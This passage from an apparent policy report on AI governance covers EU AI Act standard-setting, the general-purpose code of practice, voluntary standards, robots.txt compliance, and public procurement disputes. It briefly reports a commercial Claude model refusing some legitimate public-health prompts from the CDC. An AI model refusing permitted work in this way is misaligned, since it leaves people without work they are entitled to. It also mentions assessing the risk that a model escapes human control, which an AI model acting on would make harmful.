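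International standards still influence the rest of the work. Corporate Europe Observatory found from the committee's progress chart that more than a third of the standards under development were very similar to international ones. Civil society groups have no automatic right to take part in international committees, and some committees have turned them away.

### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, asking that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to declare their clients, and give access to minutes and working documents. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest requires access to such standards.

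The Commission answered that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the second ruling does not apply to drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and that releasing preparatory texts would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests because they sell the finished standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In her letter of 30 April 2026, she noted that the court has not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

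The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman also made non-binding suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to push the standards bodies towards more openness. This gave the complainants some support for their view that the process is too closed. For now, the employers of the people writing the standards remain secret.

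### Late standards and later duties

The Commission originally wanted CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025, 23 months after its request. That was optimistic, since European standards take six years on average. The subject was also unusually hard, because earlier harmonised standards covered the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, while the AI standards must also cover fundamental rights. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

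The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing them. Parliament and the member states adopted the amendment in mid-2026, and it also added a ban on "nudification" apps. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the amendment gives the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. Systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and policing now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer than before. AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

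Two critics who disagree about the Act both dislike the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has gained time without fixing this. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory instead fears that companies will use the extra time to sell risky systems that never have to comply.

The delay also shows that a private committee can affect the timing of a law by finishing its work late, even if no member intends to. Lawmakers could have kept the original date and left companies to comply without standards, or the Commission could have issued common specifications. Either choice would have been harder on small companies, which can't easily afford the lawyers and engineers needed to interpret the Act on their own.

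CEN and CENELEC published the standard on quality management in October 2026, and as of that month the rest were still in development. The published standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. The duties that the standards explain do not apply yet, so for now the standards belong in the first row of the scale of influence, "no change shown".

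On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules for standard-setting in general. They would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four and save businesses €300 million a year, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). The Commission could set binding deadlines and, for urgent or specialised work, send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that companies could use interim texts to help show that they comply, and that the public would get free access to standards that support EU law. Standards bodies would also have to be more transparent and do more to include small businesses and civil society.

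Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, so it is unlikely to help much with the AI standards that companies need by December 2027. Its four-year target is about twice the time the Commission originally gave JTC 21. The interim texts and the power to go to another organisation would probably have helped more, because both reduce the damage when a committee gets stuck. Faster work could also make it harder for a small charity to follow the drafts, unless the new duty to include such groups comes with funding.

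### A hiring tool sold before and after 2 December 2027

The new date matters a great deal for products launched around it. For example, a company might develop ShortList, a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act.

In the first version of the story, the company starts selling ShortList to private employers on 29 November 2027. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and Article 111 of the Act exempts systems that were already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring system in this position could stay outside it indefinitely. The company could still be selling the same program in 2032 without ever assessing it under the Act. If the company had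 designed ShortList for public authorities, it would have to comply by the end of 2030.

Even with the exemption, ShortList is subject to laws on discrimination and data protection, and to the Act's bans. One of those bans stops employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, with narrow exceptions. But an applicant who suspects unfair treatment would have to rely on discrimination and data protection law, with less information than the company would have had to record without the exemption.

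If testing takes a week longer and the company starts selling on 6 December, it needs a risk management system, a quality management system, suitable data, technical documentation, automatic records, instructions for employers, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. Before the sale, the company has to assess whether ShortList meets these requirements, which it can do itself for hiring tools. It then puts the CE mark on the product to show that it meets EU requirements. Employers who use ShortList have duties too, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

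Cited standards would make this second version much easier, because the company could follow them and rely on the presumption. Without them, it would have to work out for itself what counts as suitable data and be ready to defend its answer.

Even a good standard may not settle the hardest question. Suppose ShortList recommends 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women. A standard can require the company to measure this gap, look for the cause and record what it did. But engineers have no special authority to decide whether the remaining gap is acceptable, because that is a moral and political judgement. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, warned that the harm could remain even after a company had completed every step.

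A seven-day difference in the launch date therefore decides whether ShortList has to comply. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this gives companies an incentive to launch early, especially with the riskiest systems, because those carry the most obligations. If he is right, the Act's first large effect on release dates will be to bring some of them forward. The strength of the incentive depends on how long a product can go without a significant change. Software companies revise their products constantly, and swapping the underlying model for a newer one might well count as a significant change. To keep the exemption, a company would have to leave its program largely as it was, and competitors would soon overtake it.

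Most general-purpose AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk, because the classification depends largely on what the provider intends the system for (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). For example, a recruiter could ask an ordinary assistant to rank job applications, even though its developer never offered it as a hiring tool.

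### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It relies instead on the code of practice it published on 10 July 2025. The code affects frontier models more directly, because it applies to the laboratories that develop them rather than to companies like ShortList's.

The code was also drafted quite differently from the standards. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They wrote successive drafts and collected comments on each. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The experts finished a little over nine months after the opening meeting, about two months past the legal deadline. After the Commission's request,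 JTC 21 took more than three years to publish one harmonised standard.

Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to this process. Model providers got their own workshops with the experts, which other participants could not attend, and it expected the providers to do most of the work. The providers did have better access than anyone else, but the experts, whose names were public, decided what went into each draft. In JTC 21, company employees can write the text themselves without the public knowing who they are.

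Signing the code is voluntary. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French laboratory Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. None of the large Chinese laboratories was on the list. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

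The code's chapters on transparency and copyright concern all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is only for the most powerful ones, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing used to train them. Before releasing such a model in the EU, a company that has signed must:

- write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office
- assess the risk that the model helps people to make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, manipulates people on a large scale, or escapes human control
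- decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are
- send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases shortly afterwards

The company must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or that it has searched for evaluators and found none. This is more than California's law requires. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the code also demands extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act contains relatively little about deliberate misuse of AI agents.

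The code's main weakness is that the company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable, as OpenAI already does under its own framework. The AI Office gets the company's report at about the time of the launch and does not have to approve the launch first. A company that signed the code could still release a model that the AI Office would have advised against, as long as it had followed and documented its own criteria.

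The code also gives less legal protection than a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to them. Companies that sign get a more predictable relationship with the AI Office, which has said it will focus on whether they keep to the code. Companies that haven't signed can expect more questions about how they comply.

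### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce serious risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can seek.

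These powers put the Commission closer to the US Commerce Department than to the voluntary testers. Unlike the June order against Anthropic, a European demand would rest on a law written for AI models, and a company could challenge it in the EU's courts. But the powers are for enforcing the Act, and breaking a promise in the code is not in itself an offence. In early December 2026 the powers were only four months old, a short time for a regulator to investigate a frontier model, hear the company's side and reach a decision. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

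The code's visible effect so far is on disclosure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy European law, so the code and the Act behind it belong in the second row of the scale. The reports that laboratories send to the AI Office could be causing larger changes, such as stronger safeguards or later launches, but those reports are mostly confidential.

The code may also not cover everything in the Act. One inquiry by the Ombudsman looked at possible gaps between the two, including on how companies report energy use, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. When she closed an inquiry on models and energy on 8 October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption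 data*, 2026). The AI Office checks signatories mainly against the code, so if the code leaves something out, a laboratory can keep all its commitments and still not give the public the information lawmakers wanted.

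## Voluntary standards and why companies adopt them

A company that ignores the European standards gives up a legal advantage. Most other AI standards offer no such advantage, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring them, yet many companies adopt them. A management standard describes how an organisation should run its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. A risk framework is a guide that a company applies itself, without certification. A technical protocol specifies a signal or format so that one company's software can read what another's has written. A company can easily announce that it has adopted any of these, so the evidence that matters is whether it then changed its practices.

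### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The best-known AI management standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. To earn a certificate, a company writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems, and studies how the more consequential ones could affect people. It also assigns responsibilities, keeps records and corrects the faults it finds. An accredited certification firm audits this work. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

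The auditors look at the company's procedures and do not test its models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate shows that an organisation has a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. For PatchPilot, the imaginary tool that finds faults in software, an auditor would ask who considered the danger that criminals might use it and what the managers decided. If the records show that the managers discussed the danger and accepted it, the auditor can be satisfied. AISI's testers would instead try to make PatchPilot write an attack.

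ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to the company, its contracts or the law to define unacceptable risk. Anthropic announced its certification under the standard in January 2025. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development, and nothing in the standard prevented this.

A certificate may cover only part of a company. The one Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covered four named services. AWS reported a year later that it had passed its first annual audit with no findings.

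Nobody keeps an official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista, a training company that benefits when the standard is popular, repeats an industry estimate of about 350 certified organisations worldwide by mid-2026. Tens of thousands hold the much older equivalent certificate for information security. *LAAF* (2026) calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. The 50 standards experts interviewed for Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* described low adoption of international AI standards in general, but named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the exceptions.

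Companies announce that they have passed these audits but rarely say what they changed as a result. The standard therefore belongs in the first row of the scale of influence, "no change shown". It may still have benefits the public doesn't see, because a manager who has to sign a record accepting a risk may think harder about it, and a court can later ask for the record. IEC (2025) also sets requirements for the competence and consistency of firms that certify to the standard, whereas evaluators who test frontier models have no equivalent.

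### The NIST framework and the Texas defence

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The maker of ShortList, the imaginary hiring tool, would name the people responsible for it, write down whom it could harm, measure how differently it treats men and women, and then decide what to do about the gap. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) points out that because the framework is meant to suit every kind of AI and every use, it lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI without naming any specific evaluation. In 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI with more detailed suggestions.

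Roberts and Ziosi found no public data on who adopts which standard. Adoption of the NIST framework is even harder to measure than adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, because no auditor certifies companies to the NIST framework and a company can say it "aligns with" it however little work it has done. Changes in behaviour are harder still to measure.

Texas has given NIST's AI risk framework some legal weight. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging people to injure themselves. Only the attorney general can sue, after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem, and the penalty can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix. The company has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal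 review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

This safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it has taken certain steps, gives companies only a weak reason to adopt the framework. The Act punishes intended harm, and few companies intend to discriminate. A company can also use the defence without any framework if it found the violation through its own testing or through a complaint. Because the Act refers to the latest version of the framework, NIST can change what Texas law rewards by revising it. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

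As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and it let companies cite the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 in their defence. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) reported in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that a task force was working on changes before the law took effect. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards, but they can still decide how much to use those standards.

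### Robots.txt and what crawlers do with it

The oldest technical protocol is a text file called robots.txt. According to *75% of the web uses robots.txt* by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, the Dutch developer Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994 so that website owners could tell crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) which pages to leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, made it a formal specification in 2022. The file can't block anything, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to follow it. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026) found that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites now use it to ask AI crawlers to stay away.

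Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a controlled test at Duke University. They posted four versions of the robots.txt file on one busy university website for two weeks each, ranging from almost no restrictions to a complete ban on most bots, and measured the share of each bot's requests that followed the rules. On average, bots obeyed a rule to wait 30 seconds between pages in 62% of cases, a partial ban that left only one section of the site open in 31%, and the complete ban in 26%. Results for some well-known AI crawlers varied widely.

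| Crawler | Operator | Operator had promised to follow the file | Requests within the rules, partial ban | Requests within the rules, complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13.1% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 2.8% |

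These results come from one university's site, and some of the bad behaviour may come from programs posing as well-known crawlers. Some bots also read the file too rarely to notice a change. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked it within a week. Still, the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to collect training data did obey a complete ban, as both companies had promised.

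Two companies that sell tools for managing bots have since published conflicting figures. TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, calculated that 30% of AI bots' visits in the last quarter of 2025 ignored explicit robots.txt rules, as did 42% of visits by ChatGPT-User, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports that bots follow the rules 98.5% of the time across more than 5,000 websites. Part of the gap probably comes from the companies counting different bots. AI accounts for only 28% of the bot traffic that Known Agents sees, and the rest includes search engines, many of which have followed robots.txt for years.

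ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, shows how a voluntary promise can shrink. In 2025, Kim and colleagues listed it among the bots whose operators had promised to follow robots.txt. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, OpenAI's documentation now says that the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetching bot, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. TollBit's data suggest that the exception is becoming more important. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, visits to collect training data fell by about 15%, while visits to fetch information for answers rose by about 33%.

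### A shared signal against AI training

Robots.txt controls who may fetch a page, but many publishers care more about how the page is used afterwards. A newspaper may want to appear in search results without becoming training data. An IETF working group called AI Preferences has tried to write a shared vocabulary for such choices. Anyone can take part in the IETF's work, and drafts advance by rough consensus.

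By November 2025 the group was "back to square one" after failing to agree on its draft, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of two meetings. Search companies had explained that they train models to produce search results, so a ban on "AI training" might affect ordinary search. Others feared that a broad category of "automated processing" would cover the screen readers that blind people use. The minutes of a later meeting (IETF, 2026) record that the group had removed many of the contentious terms. Even so, the August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary*, states that its contents do not reflect consensus.

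On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a signal that Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted to the IETF the same day. A site owner adds one entry to robots.txt to refuse AI training by all participating companies. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, the signal does not stop crawlers from fetching pages or affect content that companies have already collected, and a site owner who does nothing has expressed no objection. Anthropic has begun to implement it, and OpenAI plans to do so within months. Microsoft will start in February 2027 and Google some time that year. Meta called the signal important but has not committed to it.

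The same entry will also have different effects at different companies. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, Google will usually treat it as a refusal to let its Gemini app use the site's pages in answers too, while Microsoft will keep the two choices separate. A small news site that wants readers from AI answers but doesn't want its pages used for training can therefore have both with Microsoft, but usually not with Google.

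### Labels for AI-made images

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, writes a standard for labelling images, video and sound. The camera or program that makes a file attaches a record of how it did so, and its operator signs the record with a digital key. If someone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches. An image generator can use this to label its pictures as AI-made in a form that other software can check. But the label shows only what the signer declared, and a missing label doesn't prove how a file was made, because anyone can remove the label by taking a screenshot.

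OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon all joined the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2024. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large social platforms, with the C2PA record attached by the software that made it. Only YouTube gave users any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Coalition members own some of the platforms that showed no notice. The test used a single video, but it shows that a company can join the coalition without showing the labels to its users.

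A California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms, from January 2027, to look for provenance records that follow widely adopted specifications, show users the information in them, and not knowingly remove it. The law leaves the technical format to standards bodies but requires platforms to use it.

### Why companies sign up

Companies most often say they adopt voluntary standards because customers ask them to. KPMG (2026), announcing a certificate for its Canadian firm, says that business leaders, boards and regulators increasingly want to know who is accountable for AI. KPMG also sells advice on AI accountability, so its certificate is partly an advertisement. In other industries a dominant buyer can impose a standard on its suppliers, which Roberts and Ziosi call the "New Walmart Effect". AI laboratories are few and sell to customers in every sector, so a single customer rarely has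 that power. Public buyers that demand certificates may be an exception.

Compatibility is a stronger reason where it applies. If two railways use different gauges, their trains can't share a track, and both companies lose. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024 to connect AI models to outside tools and data, spread for this reason. OpenAI, a rival, adopted it within about four months, without any law or certificate. Roberts and Ziosi observe that most AI standards are instead meant to limit harm to other people. Companies usually need some outside incentive to adopt these, because they bear the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said OpenAI was largely absent from the formal international committees.

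Reputation gives companies a reason to adopt standards, but they gain more of it from announcing adoption than from doing the work. AWS, for example, stressed that it was the first major cloud provider with the new certificate. Faveri and colleagues found that there are so many standards, frameworks and codes that companies are unsure which to follow. A company that wants a good reputation with little effort can choose the easiest.

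### Underwriters Laboratories and AI insurance

Insurers once gave manufacturers a strong reason to seek a voluntary safety mark. In 1893 they worried that the electric lighting at the Chicago World's Fair would cause a fire, and a young electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, went there to inspect the wiring. The next year he used insurers' money to open a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its engineers tested wires, lamps and fire doors, and products that passed could carry its mark. Insurers could charge more to cover a building full of untested equipment, or refuse to cover it, so owners asked for marked goods, shops stocked them, and manufacturers submitted their products for testing. Cities later wrote such testing into their electrical codes.

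The system worked because insurers paid for fire damage, had records of many earlier fires, and could learn a good deal from a laboratory test about how a lamp would behave in a house. Owners usually needed insurance, often because a lender required it.

Few of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Insurers have few past losses to study, and testers have no agreed method for predicting how a model will behave in use. A faulty lamp might burn down one house, but a faulty model could fail in thousands of companies on the same day, leaving insurers with all the claims at once. Many insurers have responded by becoming less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

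AI laboratories can also manage without insurers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay large legal claims, because insurers would not offer enough cover. Because Anthropic has large cash reserves, it doesn't need an insurer's approval to launch a model, whereas a shopkeeper in 1900 might have needed that approval to install electric light.

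Some small firms are trying to revive the UL model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Armilla AI, whose head of AI policy co-wrote the report by Faveri and colleagues, assesses AI systems before insuring them. Unlike an ISO auditor, an insurer pays if its test was wrong, which gives it an extra reason to test carefully. But these firms mostly serve companies that use AI models or build products on them, so they could affect how a bank installs a chatbot well before they affect when OpenAI or Anthropic releases its next model.

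### Who wins when companies write the rules

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that the content of international standards depends on more than technical merit. In bodies such as ISO and the IEC, where each country has one member, those who hear about proposals early and arrive with an agreed national position have the most influence. They found that this favoured European firms, because each European country has one main standards body that feeds into the international ones, while American standard-setting is split among many competing organisations.

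The evidence from AI supports Büthe and Mattli's point about information and effort. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. American multinationals have also got round their national disadvantage by placing staff on several countries' committees. But control of the text brought them less than the theory might suggest. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, and the European Commission still refused to accept it for the AI Act. OpenAI lost little by staying out of standards work, because hardly anyone has to follow the resulting standards. Büthe and Mattli studied bodies whose standards companies could not easily avoid, and no body has that position in AI yet.

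The shared training signal fits the theory less well. Publishers, search companies and laboratories could all join the IETF group, and no side could get its preferred vocabulary adopted. The laboratories then jointly announced their own version. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, said in Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* that the laboratories had decided to "unilaterally wield their collective weight". The companies reply that the signal uses the group's definition of training and that work on the rest continues. Publishers will get a usable signal sooner than they would have from the group, but only the one the companies were willing to offer, because the companies run the crawlers that must obey it.

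Another theory is that companies regulate themselves because of the threat of law, which political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied European industries such as paper and plastics and found that companies were more willing to regulate themselves when they expected legislation otherwise. If this is right, companies can be expected to promise roughly enough to make a law seem unnecessary, and to weaken their promises when the threat fades.

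The training signal matches the first prediction. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* reports that Google said it was responding partly to regulators and described the signal as consistent with the EU's code of practice. The announcement came three months after the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Google offered publishers a way to refuse training, but no payment. OpenAI's narrower reading of its duties under robots.txt is compatible with the second prediction, though competition to answer users' questions may explain it just as well.

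Google's search engine is a cleaner comparison because a regulator issued an order instead of only threatening one. Google's existing voluntary control did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out* (Mann, 2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of such features and to publish reports on its compliance. According to LBC's *Google must allow publishers to opt out of AI search results*, Google began testing a new control at once, starting with some British sites. By August it had made the control available worldwide, giving publishers outside Britain a choice that their own regulators had not ordered. This is a change in terms of use, the third row of the scale, and voluntary standards alone have produced nothing comparable for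 AI search.

### What consensus can settle

In *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025), Mueller and Yoo make the fullest case for leaving much of AI governance to private standards. They accept that standards are not binding and that industry may capture them, but argue that government regulation also has faults and that standards should not be rejected for falling short of an ideal no institution reaches. Standards bodies draw on people who know the technology, and their standards can apply across borders more easily than laws can.

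They also claim that standards can adapt faster than law, but the AI record so far does not support this. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months. JTC 21 held up part of the AI Act, and the IETF group has yet to finish its vocabulary. The 30 October signal was quick because its sponsors didn't wait for consensus.

Consensus works well for shared terms, since everyone gains from meaning the same thing by "training" or "bias". It can also produce good test methods once the science is settled. It suits record-keeping too, because companies that disagree about what is safe can still agree to record who made each decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute finds that industry-led standard-setting works well when the issues are simple and mostly technical. Roberts and Ziosi advise standards bodies to concentrate on well-established problems and leave the newest testing methods to faster organisations, such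 as AISI and industry consortia.

Consensus works badly for deciding that a product should stay off the market, because the companies setting the standard would have to agree on a limit that might stop their own launches, and any of them can object. Many of the choices are also moral. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard based on the American four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as a possible sign of discrimination. Participants in the IETF meetings similarly said that balancing the interests of publishers and users was a job for legislators.

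Underwriters Laboratories (UL) could refuse to certify a product because engineers and insurers both knew what counted as a failure. For AI, standards bodies could write the tests and let an elected government set the threshold for passing.

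## Public purchasing

Governments can also set minimum standards for AI products as customers. Without a new law, a public body can refuse a product that fails its tests, which gives a company that wants the sale a reason to change the product. Ramos, in *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*, calls public procurement a "powerful lever" over AI and puts it at roughly 13% of GDP in the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

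Public bodies in the EU spend more than €2 trillion a year on purchases. Very little of that money buys AI, though reliable totals are hard to find. According to *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* (Sinha, 2025), the European Commission committed €1.3 billion to AI-based technologies for 2025 to 2027, which averages about 0.02% of public purchasing a year. The comparison is rough, because the €1.3 billion also covers digital identity wallets and leaves out what ministries, hospitals and cities spend from their own budgets. Even at twenty times that figure, AI would be less than half a percent of public purchasing.

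### From the specification to the renewal

A hospital that wants a program to turn recorded consultations into medical notes starts by writing a specification. This describes what the product must do and how well, including, for instance, how many errors it may make with patients who have strong accents. The hospital then publishes a tender, and companies bid. It has the most power at this stage, because the bidders are still competing and procurement law often limits how far a buyer can change the terms later.

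The contract turns the requirements into duties. Clauses for an AI product usually cover:

- testing, before the hospital starts using the program and again whenever the vendor changes the underlying model
- data use, such as a ban on training models with patients' recordings
- audit, so that the hospital or an outside inspector can examine logs and error reports
- exit, so that the hospital can leave if the program fails, and take its records with it in a usable format

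When the contract is up for renewal, the hospital can ask for changes or switch suppliers, but it will have less bargaining power if its wards have come to depend on the program.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new model of Anthropic's Claude before approving it for use, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests and could not see what the military typed into the model.

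### Buyers that changed a product or dropped it

Dutch public bodies have won changes by negotiating together. In 2018 a privacy review for the justice ministry found that Microsoft's Office software was sending the company large amounts of data about how civil servants used it. Microsoft changed the software and the contract, and in November 2019 it extended new privacy terms to its commercial customers worldwide. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, advised its members not to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Office, partly because Microsoft had not explained clearly enough what personal data it collected. Microsoft made changes, and in 2025 SURF lowered its rating of the risks from high to medium. Both cases belong in the third row of the scale of influence, a change in terms of use or safeguards.

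In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed a model with fewer restrictions. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The change was probably sensible, because a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases.

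Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter, a system of microphones and software that detects gunfire, by not renewing its contract. The city's inspector general reported in 2021 that police found evidence of a gun crime after only about 9% of alerts. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against the system, announced in February 2024 that he would not renew the contract, and the city switched the system off that September. Supporters objected that the alerts got help to shooting victims faster. For Chicago this was a stop, the last row of the scale, but the company kept selling the system to other cities.

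### When the vendor defines the need

Sinha argues that vendors often end up deciding what the state needs. Sinha's main example is digital identity. Governments could give people legal identity, pay benefits and prevent fraud with systems that protect privacy. Many instead bought systems that open people's data to private companies, because a small group of suppliers, including Thales and IDEMIA, promoted that design and few others could meet the narrow tender requirements. Sinha also blames officials for relying on vendors' expertise instead of examining the problem themselves.

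The article is an opinion piece and does not trace any tender from the vendor's pitch to the signed contract. Its list of vendors also includes MOSIP, an open-source platform that governments can adapt themselves. But the mechanism is plausible, and Sinha sees it again in the Commission's AI spending, which began with a commitment to AI before anyone had worked out which problems it would solve. A hospital that starts by deciding to "buy some AI" has little to put in its specification, which lets a salesperson fill in the rest.

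### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In the best-known dispute over a public buyer's terms, the buyer wanted fewer limits than the seller did. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a special version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, among other work, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those bans in place, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The bans existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not monitor how the military used the model or switch it off.

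In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

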